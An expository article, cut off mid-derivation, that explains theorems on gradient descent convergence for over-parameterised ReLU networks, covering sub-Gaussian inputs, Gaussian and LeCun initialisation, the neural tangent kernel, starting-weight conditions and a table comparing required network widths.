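# Sub-Gaussian data and Gaussian initialisation in the theory of neural network training

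## Why convergence proofs assume random inputs and random starting weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the function's outputs match known answers, called labels, on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In practice, large networks trained this way routinely reach zero error on their training examples, even with random labels. This is not an obvious result, because the error is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could stop where the error is still large.

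Since 2018, a series of theorems has explained why training converges for sufficiently wide networks. Many of them assume that the inputs come from a sub-Gaussian distribution, which means roughly that extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve, and that the starting weights are independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

### The network and its loss

Most of this theory concerns a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = V·φ(Wx). The input x is a list of d numbers. W has one row for each of the m hidden units, and m is the width of the network. φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. V combines the m results into the output. The N training inputs, each scaled to length √d, form the rows of a matrix X. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and labels.

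Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, multiplies it by a small step size, and subtracts the result from that weight. Proofs often first analyse the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which the weights change smoothly over time.

A network is over-parameterised when it has many more weights than training examples. If no two inputs coincide, some choice of weights in such a network fits the data, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent finds it. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that gradient descent does find such weights at a width polynomial in N, the number of training examples. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) reports that width as order N²⁴ and proves convergence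 at a width of only about N^1.25. The comparison is not quite fair, since the older theorem covers deep networks and assumes less about the data.

LeCun initialisation draws each starting weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one divided by the number of inputs to its layer, so 1/d for W and 1/m for V. If the network's inputs have length √d, each hidden unit then receives a standard normal variable, whatever the dimension. Some papers instead draw every weight with variance 1 and divide each layer's result by the square root of its number of inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the two conventions can represent the same functions but train at different speeds, because the division also shrinks the derivatives. Rates from papers that use different conventions therefore need converting before they can be compared.

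### Why the loss can fall exponentially

Let H be the N by m matrix of hidden-unit outputs on the training inputs. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value of H is its operator norm, written ‖H‖. The smallest is defined here as the least factor by which the transpose Hᵀ stretches any vector of N entries, which equals the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of HHᵀ. We write s₀ for this smallest singular value at the start of training. It is always zero if m is less than N.

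For example, two hidden units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) map the input (1, 1) to 1 and 1. They map the input (1, −1) to 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. So H has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and HHᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38. Their square roots are the operator norm of H, 1.62, and its smallest singular value s₀, 0.62.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced, also includes the first layer's contribution. For each training input, the network's output has a list of derivatives, one for each weight. The NTK is the N by N matrix of inner products between these lists. The derivatives with respect to V are the hidden outputs, so they contribute HHᵀ. The derivatives with respect to W add a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. In the example, with V = (1, −1), this added matrix has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros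 elsewhere, so the NTK has rows (6, 1) and (1, 3), and its smallest eigenvalue is 2.70.

Now write r for the vector of the N errors, output minus label, so that the loss is ½‖r‖². Under gradient flow the errors obey

dr/dt = −(NTK)·r,

and the loss therefore changes at the rate −rᵀ(NTK)r. Since the NTK is at least HHᵀ, this rate is at most −s²‖r‖², or −2s² times the loss, where s is the current smallest singular value of H. A quantity that always loses at least a fixed fraction of itself per unit of time decays exponentially. If s never drops below some positive number c, the loss at time t is at most its starting value times exp(−2c²t). Polaczyk and Cyranka prove the general version, with the integral of s² over time in the exponent, and take care of the kink in the ReLU, where no ordinary derivative exists.

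If H kept its starting value in the example, this bound would halve the loss every 0.91 units of time. The NTK's own eigenvalue gives a rate about seven times faster. So the bound through H is pessimistic, but it leaves one fairly simple matrix to control. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, take the other route: they freeze V, train only W, and work with the part of the NTK that W contributes. (They call that matrix H, which invites confusion.)

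H changes as W moves. A change in W can lower the smallest singular value, s, by at most the operator norm of the data, ‖X‖, times the size of the change. The proof then has to show that the loss vanishes before W moves far enough to bring s to zero. A starting condition is an inequality in the data and the initial weights that guarantees this. Loosely, it requires s₀ to be large compared with the initial loss, the initial weights and ‖X‖.

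Width helps because a change in the network's output can be spread over many weights, so each moves only a little. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) likewise relies on the weights staying in a small region around their starting values in its proof for deep classifiers. In the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues study, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network with smooth activations does not change during training.

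### Why no theorem covers every dataset and every start

The first reason papers usually give is that training a network is NP-hard in the worst case. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that experts believe have none. Zou and colleagues cite a 1989 result of Blum and Rivest for this, but that result concerns units that output only 0 or 1. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) notes this limitation and proves that minimising squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU.

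*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) translates a logic puzzle into labelled points in the plane, so that a network with a given number of ReLUs can fit every point exactly if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Training is therefore NP-hard even when the inputs have only two dimensions and the only question is whether the error can be exactly zero.

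NP-hardness explains less about the theory of wide networks than its frequent appearance in introductions suggests. Froese and Hertrich assume that the width m is smaller than the number of training points N, because an exact fit always exists when m ≥ N, provided equal inputs have equal labels. Unless P equals NP, their result means that no efficient method works for every dataset at every width, but it does not by itself rule out a convergence theorem that covers every dataset at large width.

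Duplicate inputs remain an obstacle at any width. Two identical inputs with different labels cannot both be fitted, which is why Allen-Zhu and colleagues call distinct inputs a minimal requirement. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) observe in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer Followed by Pyramidal Topology* that identical inputs produce identical rows in H, which makes s₀ zero even if the labels are equal. Near-duplicate inputs make s₀ small. Replacing the second input of the example with (1.1, 0.89), which is close to the first, reduces s₀² from 0.38 to 0.011 and makes the guaranteed rate of decay about 34 times slower, whatever the labels are.

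Bad starting weights can also stall or limit training. If all weights are zero, every derivative is zero and the weights never change. If all hidden units start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they always receive the same updates, and the network behaves as though it had one hidden unit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this symmetry to explain why practitioners randomise the starting weights. A ReLU unit whose input is negative on every training example outputs zero and has zero gradient, so its weights don't change.

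Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, studied networks that are "born dead", meaning constant over the whole range of inputs before training starts. They proved that any gradient-based method can only turn such a network into another constant function. In their simulations, a ten-layer network with two units per layer, trained to fit |x|, collapsed to a constant in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. Wider networks are less likely to be born dead. For one hidden layer of m units, with weights drawn from distributions symmetric about zero, their upper bound on the probability is 2⁻ᵐ, which is below one in a thousand for ten units.

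Training can still fail from a random start. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, give a dataset of three points on which gradient flow from a sufficiently small random start never reaches zero loss at any width, including infinite width. The inputs lie near (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with labels near 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLUs can fit this data, because |x| = φ(x) + φ(−x). But while the weights are tiny, all the active units with positive output weights turn towards a single direction, and from then on act as one unit. Training ends at the best linear fit, which predicts roughly two thirds at all three points.

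The threshold for "small" depends on the data and not on m, whereas the starting weights in the example shrink like 1/√m. With LeCun initialisation, by contrast, each row of W has length close to 1 however wide the network is. The theorems therefore require a suitable scale as well as randomness.

### Two random draws and their independence

A proof can exclude bad datasets and bad starting weights by listing them, or by drawing the inputs and weights at random and showing that bad cases are improbable. The two random draws serve different purposes, and a theorem may use only one. Du and colleagues fix the inputs, require that no two be parallel, and draw only the starting weights at random. Polaczyk and Cyranka also draw the inputs at random, from a sub-Gaussian distribution on the sphere of radius √d. This gives them an explicit rate, whereas the bound of Du and colleagues contains an eigenvalue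 that depends on the data and could be very small.

Convergence proofs often assume random inputs because such inputs are likely to be spread out. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) first shows that, with probability close to one, every input's squared length is of order d, the input dimension, and every inner product between two different inputs is smaller than d by a power of N, the number of inputs. This step uses only the data, and the proof turns to the weights afterwards. *Bounds for the Smallest Eigenvalue of the NTK for Arbitrary Spherical Data* (2024) replaces the assumption of a distribution with a measure of how close to parallel the inputs are, and its bounds hold even if d stays fixed while N grows.

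Handling the data first and the weights second is valid only if the weights are drawn independently of the data, a third assumption that often goes unstated. Polaczyk and Cyranka formally assume that W and V are independent of each other, but they do not list independence from X, even though an argument of this kind relies on it.

If we draw Gaussian weights and then flip the sign of every row of W whose product with the first training input is positive, every hidden unit outputs zero on that input, so H has a row of zeros and s₀ is zero. Yet if that input is uniformly random on the sphere, each row of W, examined alone, still has exactly a Gaussian distribution. Tests of the weights one row at a time, or of the inputs by themselves, would therefore not detect the problem. The assumption that the weights are independent of the inputs holds automatically in ordinary training from scratch,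 because a random number generator supplies the weights. It may not hold for weights from earlier training on related data.

### The two steps of a typical proof

The arguments usually have two parts, which Nguyen and Mondelli separate unusually clearly. Their main theorem involves no probability. It covers deep networks that use a smooth activation instead of the ReLU, with at least N units in the first hidden layer and later layers that do not widen. If the starting weights satisfy two inequalities, gradient descent with a small enough step size multiplies the loss by at most a fixed factor below one at each iteration.

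They then ask when the inequalities hold. For one specially scaled initialisation, N units in the first layer are enough. For LeCun initialisation, the width must be of order N²/λ², up to logarithms and a factor that depends on depth, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of HHᵀ per hidden unit. This result still holds for any inputs on the sphere. They use the sub-Gaussian assumption only at the end, to show that λ stays above a constant as N and d grow, provided N is at most a fixed power of d. Polaczyk and Cyranka follow the same plan for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and reduce the N² in the width requirement to N^1.25. The textbook *Mathematical Theory of Deep Learning* (2024) also proves convergence from general assumptions, then verifies them for wide networks with random weights.

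"Verifies" here means with high probability, that is, with probability tending to one as the sample size or the width grows. Some theorems instead let the reader choose a failure probability p and charge for it in width. In the 2018 theorem of Du and colleagues the required width grows like 1/p³, so cutting the risk of failure from 10% to 1% makes the network a thousand times wider. (They used only the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper ones to do better.)

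When the data and the starting weights are both random, a proof has to add up the probabilities that either draw is unfavourable. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) allows a total failure probability of p. Two thirds of p covers events from earlier in the proof, one sixth covers the lower bound on the NTK's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation, and one sixth covers a bound on how many hidden units are close to switching on or off.

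If we replace the Gaussian weights or the sub-Gaussian inputs with something else, the probability-free theorem still holds and only the verification needs redoing. For a particular dataset and draw of weights, we can check the inequality on a computer instead of using probability. Training can still succeed if the check fails, because the starting condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the small example above, two copies of the input (1, 1) with the same label make s₀ zero, and gradient flow still fits them.

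## The condition on the starting weights that guarantees convergence

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Polaczyk and Cyranka proved in 2022 that gradient flow brings the loss to zero whenever

(a·c₁/s₀³ + a²·c₂/s₀⁵) · exp(4c·a²/s₀⁴) < 1/8.

Here a is the square root of the initial loss, and s₀ is the smallest singular value of the hidden-output matrix H at the start. The other numbers measure the data and the starting weights:

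c₁ = 2√2·‖X‖²·‖V‖_F

c₂ = 2·‖X‖³·‖W‖_F

c = ‖X‖²

The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is never smaller than the operator norm, and for a large random matrix it is usually much larger.

Anyone can compute these quantities before training starts. The inequality is very sensitive to s₀, which appears only in denominators and at high powers. For example, halving s₀ multiplies a²·c₂/s₀⁵ by 32. If the inequality holds, the loss at time t is at most its initial value times exp(−s₀²t).

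### Why the inequality is enough

As the previous section explained, the loss falls at a rate of at least 2s² times its current value, where s is the current smallest singular value of H. That section also explained that moving W changes s by at most ‖X‖ times the Frobenius norm of the change in W.

The bound on s holds because the ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so H changes by no more than the hidden units' inputs do. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of H can change by more than H itself does.

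It remains to bound how far W moves. The gradient reaches W through V, so W moves at a speed of at most √2·‖X‖·‖V‖_F times the square root of the loss. In the same way, V moves at a speed of at most √2·‖X‖·‖W‖_F times the square root of the loss. Let E be the integral of the square root of the loss from the start up to the current time. If V kept its starting value, W would travel at most √2·‖X‖·‖V‖_F·E, and s would change by at most ½c₁E. But V grows in the meantime and pushes W harder, which can change s by a further ½c₂E². The growth of W then speeds up V, and so on. Grönwall's inequality, a standard bound for quantities that feed their own growth, collects all the later rounds into one exponential factor:

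change in s ≤ ½(c₁E + c₂E²)·exp(cE²).

Now suppose that s has so far lost no more than a quarter of its starting value. Then the square root of the loss has stayed below a·exp(−½s₀²t), and the integral of that function over all time is 2a/s₀². So E is at most 2a/s₀². Putting this value into the bound on the change in s gives less than s₀/4 exactly when

4(a·c₁/s₀³ + 2a²·c₂/s₀⁵)·exp(4c·a²/s₀⁴) < 1,

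and the theorem's condition implies this. As long as s has lost no more than a quarter, it has therefore lost strictly less than a quarter. Since s changes continuously, it can never cross that line, and the supposition holds for all time.

### From the inequality to a width of N^1.25

The assumptions on the data and the starting weights supply a size for each quantity. Take LeCun initialisation, a single output, labels of order 1 and an input dimension d that is at most N but at least some fixed power of N. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

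- a² ≈ N, because each of the N errors is of order 1;
- ‖V‖_F ≈ 1, because V has m entries of variance 1/m;
- ‖W‖_F ≈ √m, because W has dm entries of variance 1/d;
- ‖X‖² ≈ N, because sub-Gaussian inputs do not pile up in any one direction;
- s₀² ≈ m, because each of the m random hidden units adds a similar amount to HHᵀ.

With these sizes, a·c₁/s₀³ becomes (N/m)^1.5, a²·c₂/s₀⁵ becomes N^2.5/m², and the exponent becomes (N/m)². A width m a little above N makes the first term and the exponent small, but the second term is small only if m exceeds about N^1.25. For N = 10,000 training examples, that is 100,000 hidden units, whereas a bound of order N² would require 100 million.

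These figures leave out constants and describe only how the width grows. Keeping the factor 2 in c₂ and the 1/8 on the right-hand side raises the required width to about 4N^1.25, or 400,000 units. The constant in s₀² matters more. If s₀² were m/10 instead of m, the required width would rise by a further factor of 10^1.25, about 18, to roughly 7 million.

The published corollary also covers several outputs and other scales for V. With k outputs, the width grows like √k·N^1.25, so ten outputs need about three times as many hidden units as one. If the variance of V's entries is m^(−ρ) instead of 1/m, the exponent of N becomes 2.5/(1+ρ), which equals 1 at ρ = 1.5. However, the corollary assumes that the labels are no larger than the order of the network's initial outputs, which shrink like m^(−1/4) at ρ = 1.5. If the labels stay of order 1, a smaller V does not reduce the width, because a² stays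 near N and the term that sets the width does not contain ‖V‖_F.

An illustration, though not a theorem, shows how much the proof relies on the size of ‖X‖². Suppose ‖X‖² rises from N to N·d, the largest value possible for N inputs of length √d, while the other sizes stay fixed. The decisive term becomes N^2.5·d^1.5/m², so the width becomes N^1.25·d^0.75. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, that is about 3.2 million units instead of 100,000.

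‖X‖² can reach its maximum of N·d only if all inputs are parallel, which would make s₀ zero or close to it. But a dataset can come within a factor of two of that maximum without s₀ collapsing. For example, if every input is the sum of one fixed vector and a random vector of equal length orthogonal to it, then ‖X‖² is at least N·d/2, while typical pairs of inputs are about 60 degrees apart. These inputs violate the sub-Gaussian assumption because their projection on the fixed vector grows like √d.

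### Deep networks and a start built to satisfy the condition

Nguyen and Mondelli's 2020 theorem for deep networks with smooth activations has the same kind of condition, consisting of two inequalities. The weight matrices are W₁ to W_L, where W₁ and W₂ correspond to W and V, and H is the output of the first hidden layer.

The condition involves the smallest slope of the activation function, γ, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1. For each layer l from 3 to L, let p_l be the operator norm of W_l and q_l its smallest singular value. For the first two layers, let p_l stand for ⅔(1 + ‖W_l‖). Write r₀ for the initial errors, so that ‖r₀‖ = √2·a, and set

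K = (γ⁴/3)·(6/γ²)^L · ‖X‖_F·‖r₀‖ · (p₃⋯p_L)/(q₃⋯q_L)².

Gradient descent with a small enough step size then converges if

s₀² ≥ K·max(p₁, p₂, 2p₁p₂/min(p_l·q_l)) and s₀³ ≥ 2K·‖X‖·p₂,

where the minimum runs over layers 3 to L. The inequality for s₀² keeps every weight matrix close to its starting value, so that the later layers continue to pass the gradient back. The inequality for s₀³ keeps the smallest singular value of H above s₀/2.

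K grows quickly with depth because each extra layer multiplies it by 6/γ², which is 600 for γ = 0.1, before counting that layer's own p_l/q_l². For the ReLU, γ is zero, so the formula is undefined. The ReLU's slope also jumps at zero, whereas the proof requires a slope that changes gradually. Nguyen and Mondelli left the ReLU case open and considered γ = 0 the more fundamental obstacle.

Their specially scaled start satisfies both inequalities by design and needs only N units in the first layer. W₁ can be any matrix that makes s₀ positive, such as a LeCun draw. W₂ is zero, or random and very small, so the network's initial output is close to zero and ‖r₀‖ is at most 2‖Y‖_F, where Y holds the labels. The matrices from W₃ on are large, for example a multiple c of the identity matrix, which gives p_l = q_l = c. Each such layer contributes a factor of 1/c to K. As c grows, K approaches zero while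 s₀ and p₁ stay the same, so both inequalities hold for large enough c.

The only condition this initialisation places on the data is that some W₁ makes s₀ positive, which is true of almost every dataset when the activation is smooth enough.

*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) extended the result to ReLU networks by moving the wide layer from the first hidden layer to the last. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the outputs of that last hidden layer, so the slope of the activation does not appear in the lower bound on the gradient. Nguyen constructed the starting weights by setting the output layer to zero and multiplying all the hidden weights by a large number β.

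Enlarging the hidden weights W can make the condition hold, as the small network of the previous section shows. Its inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its hidden units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If V is zero and the labels are 1 and −1, then a = 1, c₁ = 0, c₂ = 8, c = 2 and s₀ = 0.62. The left-hand side of Polaczyk and Cyranka's inequality is then about 6 × 10²⁵, but the condition requires it to be below 0.125. Multiplying W by β multiplies s₀ and c₂ by β and does not change a or c, so both a²·c₂/s₀⁵ and the exponent fall like 1/β⁴. With β = 5.3 the left-hand side is 0.12, and the condition holds with only as many hidden units as examples.

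The drawback is that large hidden weights barely change, relative to their size, during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model on fixed random features. This is known as lazy training. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to Nguyen and Mondelli's constructed initialisation. It also tests the effect of scale on networks with one hidden layer, trained to imitate another network on images of handwritten digits. The tests held the product of the two layers' initial scales fixed and varied their ratio. Training error reached zero at every ratio, but the error on new images was lower when V was larger relative to W. A constructed initialisation with V = 0 and a large W is at the unfavourable end of that range.

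For LeCun initialisation and one hidden layer, Nguyen's convergence guarantee requires a width m of order N². The proof requires V to move by at most 1 and estimates its movement at about N/√m, so m must exceed N². Polaczyk and Cyranka removed this limit and accounted for V's movement only through its effect on W. They also measured the data by ‖X‖, which is about √N for sub-Gaussian inputs, instead of Nguyen's ‖X‖_F, which is √(Nd) for any inputs of length √d.

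Nguyen's bound for deep ReLU networks is N³ times the cube of either d or the width of the other hidden layers, whichever is larger. It is often quoted as N³, but it is close to that only if d and that width are both very small powers of N. The bound also requires output weights smaller than those in LeCun's initialisation, with variance m^(−4/3), where m is the width of the wide layer.

### Smaller widths for ReLU networks

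The exponent 1.25 comes from bounding the speeds of W and V separately and letting each amplify the other, rather than from a limit of the general approach. One can instead compare the joint distance that all the weights travel with the reduction in error along the way.

Under gradient flow, the weights move at a speed equal to the length g of the gradient, and the error ‖r‖ falls at the rate g²/‖r‖. For each unit of distance travelled, the error therefore falls by g/‖r‖. This is at least s, because the part of the gradient that belongs to V has length ‖Hᵀr‖, which is at least s‖r‖. After the weights have travelled a distance ℓ, s is still at least s₀ − ‖X‖ℓ. Adding up the error removed until this bound reaches zero gives s₀²/(2‖X‖). So if

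s₀² > 2·‖X‖·‖r₀‖,

the error runs out before s does, and the loss converges to zero exponentially.

This condition is easier to satisfy than Polaczyk and Cyranka's, which always implies it. Since s₀ is at most ‖X‖·‖W‖_F, their inequality keeps 2‖X‖·‖r₀‖ below about 0.71·s₀². With the sizes listed above, the simpler condition requires only that m exceed a constant times N, up to logarithms. For N = 10,000 and the same constants as before, this gives about 28,000 units instead of 400,000. The required width also grows less when ‖X‖² rises to N·d. It becomes N·√d, which for d = 100 is about 100,000 with constants ignored, instead of 3.2 million.

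The argument relies on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the squared gradient from below in terms of the loss. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) traces such bounds back to work by Polyak in the 1960s. As written here, the argument covers only infinitely small steps, and finite steps need extra work because the ReLU's slope jumps.

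*Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) does this for inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, and also bounds the movement of the weights in terms of the fall in error. The theorem allows different step sizes for W and V. Under LeCun initialisation, the paper gives the resulting width as roughly the larger of N and N²/d, which improves on N^1.25 only when d exceeds N^0.75.

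That figure may be too pessimistic. The theorem uses weights of order 1, so the paper converts LeCun initialisation into a ratio of step sizes, which it gives as m/N. But a gradient step on a weight that has been divided by √k acts like a step k times as large on the undivided weight. LeCun initialisation divides W by √d and V by √m, so the ratio should apparently be m/d. The theorem would then require only that m be somewhat larger than N + d, which agrees with the argument above.

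An argument based on s₀ needs at least N hidden units, because s₀ is zero when m is less than N. Dana and colleagues manage with fewer by using the other part of the neural tangent kernel, which comes from W. If the inputs are almost orthogonal, that part is almost diagonal. Its diagonal entry for a given input is the input's squared length times the sum of the squared output weights of the hidden units that are active on it. The loss therefore keeps falling as long as every input has at least one active unit.

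A hidden unit is useful for an input if it is active on that input and its output weight has the same sign as the label. At the start of training, each unit has a one in four chance of being useful for a given input. With N inputs and m hidden units, the chance that some input has no useful unit is therefore at most N·(3/4)^m, which is below a chosen failure probability p once m reaches 4·log(N/p). Dana and colleagues prove that every input that starts with a useful unit keeps one throughout training. For N = 10,000 and p = 1%, 56 hidden units are enough for a fixed dataset that meets their condition on the correlations between inputs.

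To guarantee such weak correlations for sub-Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions, the dimension d must be at least of order N², which is 100 million for N = 10,000. Labels must also be bounded away from zero, and the loss is only guaranteed to fall at a rate of order 1/N. Each output weight must start at least as large as the length of the corresponding row of W. LeCun initialisation violates this condition because its rows have length about 1 and its output weights are about 1/√m. The paper gives an example in which training fails without this condition, but does not claim that the condition is always necessary.

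### How the theorems compare

Earlier theorems for ReLU networks did not assume random inputs, and they required far larger widths. According to Song and colleagues, the 2018 theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width of order N⁶. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) reduced the width required by Allen-Zhu and colleagues from N²⁴ to N⁸ for inputs at least a distance δ apart.

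The N^1.5 figure in Song and colleagues' own theorem is the total number of weights in the network. The width is N^1.5/d, which falls to N when d reaches √N. The theorem covers smooth activations and trains both layers. However, it assumes that the squared labels sum to at most 1, so a typical label has size 1/√N, or 0.01 for N = 10,000. It also assumes that V stays bounded throughout training, which nobody can check from the starting weights alone.

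In the table, widths leave out constants and logarithms, and "built" means starting weights that the authors constructed to satisfy their condition.

| Theorem | Network | Starting weights | Inputs | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | One hidden layer, ReLU, only W moves | Gaussian W | No two parallel | N⁶, times a factor that depends on the data |
| Zou and Gu, 2019 | ReLU, figure for one hidden layer | Random | At least δ apart | N⁸/δ⁴ |
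| Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020 | Deep, smooth activation | Built | Almost any | N |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020 | Deep, smooth activation | LeCun | Sub-Gaussian | N² |
| Nguyen, 2021 | Deep, ReLU | Built | Any that allow s₀ > 0 | N |
| Nguyen, 2021 | One hidden layer, ReLU | LeCun | Sub-Gaussian | N² |
| Song and colleagues, 2021 | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Gaussian | Unit length, well spread | N^1.5/d, for d up to √N |
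| Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022 | One hidden layer, ReLU | LeCun | Sub-Gaussian | N^1.25 |
| Razborov, 2022 | One hidden layer, ReLU | LeCun | Uniform on the sphere | Larger of N and N²/d, as published |
| Dana and colleagues, 2025 | One hidden layer, ReLU | Output weights at least as large as the rows of W | Sub-Gaussian, d of order N² or more | log N |

The widths cannot be ranked by size alone, because a smaller width often requires stronger assumptions. The rows for ReLU networks with LeCun initialisation are the most comparable. In those rows, the published width fell from N² in 2021 to N^1.25 in 2022, and later that year to N for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere whose dimension is close to N.

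### Step sizes and experiments

In practice, people train with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Polaczyk and Cyranka prove that this also works at width N^1.25. For any target loss, there is a threshold such that almost every step size below it reaches the target with high probability. The theorem gives no formula for the threshold, because the proof uses only the fact that the path of stochastic gradient descent approaches that of gradient flow as the steps shrink. For a step size η and batches of b examples, the theorem bounds the number of steps by a quantity of order N/(η·b·m) times a logarithm. Without a value for η, this doesn't bound the total computation needed for training.

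Nguyen's theorem gives an explicit but tiny step size for ordinary gradient descent. With the sizes for LeCun initialisation, it is of order d/(N·m²). For N = 10,000, d = 100 and m = N², the step size is a few times 10⁻¹⁸, and the theorem then guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of e in around 20 billion steps. Razborov's step sizes are explicit up to logarithmic factors, and also shrink like 1/m² or faster.

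In experiments, training succeeds with much larger steps and much smaller networks. Polaczyk and Cyranka trained networks on 200 random points from the sphere with random labels of 1 and −1, using a step size of 0.002 when training both layers and 0.15 when training only W. Their results suggested that a width of around N/d is enough, which gives the network about as many weights as there are examples.

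Razborov trained only W, on inputs of dimension 100, with 100 to 1,000 examples and widths from 100 to 1,000. Every run in the main series converged, although some of the largest needed a smaller step size. In the runs with 100 hidden units and 1,000 examples, s₀ was zero, so no condition based on s₀ could have predicted that they would converge.

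## Sub-Gaussian inputs

The width of N^1.25 depends on two estimates that the previous section used without proof: ‖X‖² is of order N, and s₀² is of order m. The first follows directly from the sub-Gaussian assumption. So does most of the proof of the second, since the assumption implies that the average of HHᵀ over the random weights has no eigenvalue close to zero.

### One variable

A random number z is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. Polaczyk and Cyranka measure the heaviness by the norm

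ψ = inf{t > 0 : E exp(z²/t²) ≤ 2},

where E is the average over the distribution of z. A standard normal variable has ψ = √(8/3), about 1.63. A random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, has ψ = 1/√(log 2), about 1.20. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) A variable that never exceeds M in absolute value has a norm of at most 1.20·M.

Two other descriptions are equivalent. The first is a tail bound, under which the probability that |z| exceeds u is at most 2·exp(−u²/ψ²). This follows from Markov's inequality applied to exp(z²/ψ²). The second is a moment bound, under which the p-th root of E|z|^p grows no faster than a constant times ψ√p. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) proves that each description implies the others, up to a fixed constant factor. It defines the norm through the moments, so its values differ slightly from those above,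 but a norm that is bounded under one definition is also bounded under the other.

Sub-exponential variables have heavier tails, which fall like exp(−u/ψ) instead of exp(−u²/ψ²). Their moments grow like p instead of √p. A waiting time with an exponential distribution is an example, and so is the square of any sub-Gaussian variable. (Writers on heavy tails often use "subexponential" for nearly the opposite, tails that fall more slowly than any exponential.)

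### Vectors and three test cases

The sub-Gaussian norm of a random vector x is the largest sub-Gaussian norm of its projections ⟨x, u⟩ over all unit vectors u. The theorems need a single bound on this norm that holds for every dimension d. If the bound could depend on d, every random input of length √d would satisfy the condition, because its projections are at most √d in absolute value and its sub-Gaussian norm is therefore at most 1.20·√d.

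A sub-Gaussian norm of at most ψ implies that the average of ⟨x, u⟩² is at most ψ² in every direction u. Because each input has squared length d, these averages add up to d over d perpendicular directions, so the inputs must spread over at least d/ψ² directions. Inputs that lie in a q-dimensional subspace have a norm of at least √(d/q). The assumption therefore excludes low-dimensional data as well as extreme values.

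A random vector is sub-Gaussian if its coordinates are independent, with mean zero and bounded sub-Gaussian norms, as Vershynin shows. An example is a vector of d random signs, which has length exactly √d. But the coordinates need not be independent, as the first of three test cases shows. The inputs have length √d in all three cases.

A uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √d is sub-Gaussian, although its coordinates depend on each other because their squares must add up to d. For every d, its projection on any direction exceeds u with probability at most exp(−u²/2), and the projection's even moments never exceed those of a standard normal variable. The sub-Gaussian norm is therefore at most 1.63 in every dimension.

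**A randomly chosen coordinate vector times √d.** One coordinate, picked at random, equals √d and the others are zero. The projection on the first axis is √d with probability 1/d and zero otherwise, so

E exp(z²/t²) = 1 − 1/d + exp(d/t²)/d.

This equals 2 when exp(d/t²) = d + 1, and no other direction gives a larger value. The norm is therefore √(d/log(d+1)), which is 4.7 for d = 100 and 33 for d = 10,000. (Vershynin gives √d, without the logarithm, and also concludes that one should not think of this vector as sub-Gaussian.) The input is bounded, and its mean squared projection is 1 in every direction, as on the sphere. So neither boundedness nor equal variance in all directions is enough to keep the norm from growing with d.

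**Inputs with a large common mean.** If the inputs have a mean of length ρ√d, their sub-Gaussian norm is at least 1.20·ρ√d. In the previous section's example, a fixed vector plus a random perpendicular vector of equal length, the norm is therefore at least 0.85·√d.

The second case, coordinate vectors, fails because inputs coincide. With d = 10,000, about 120 draws are enough to make a duplicate more likely than not, and a duplicate makes s₀ zero. ‖X‖² is d times the number of inputs that share the most common coordinate, which exceeds the larger of N and d by at most a logarithmic factor. In the third case, inputs with a common mean practically never coincide, but the mean makes ‖X‖² at least N·d/2. Subtracting the mean and rescaling fixes the third case but doesn't help with the second.

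### The size of ‖X‖

‖X‖ is the largest value of ‖Xu‖ over all directions u. For a single direction, ‖Xu‖² is the sum of the N squared projections ⟨xᵢ, u⟩². Each of them satisfies E exp(⟨xᵢ, u⟩²/ψ²) ≤ 2 by definition, and since the inputs are independent, these averages multiply:

E exp(‖Xu‖²/ψ²) ≤ 2^N.

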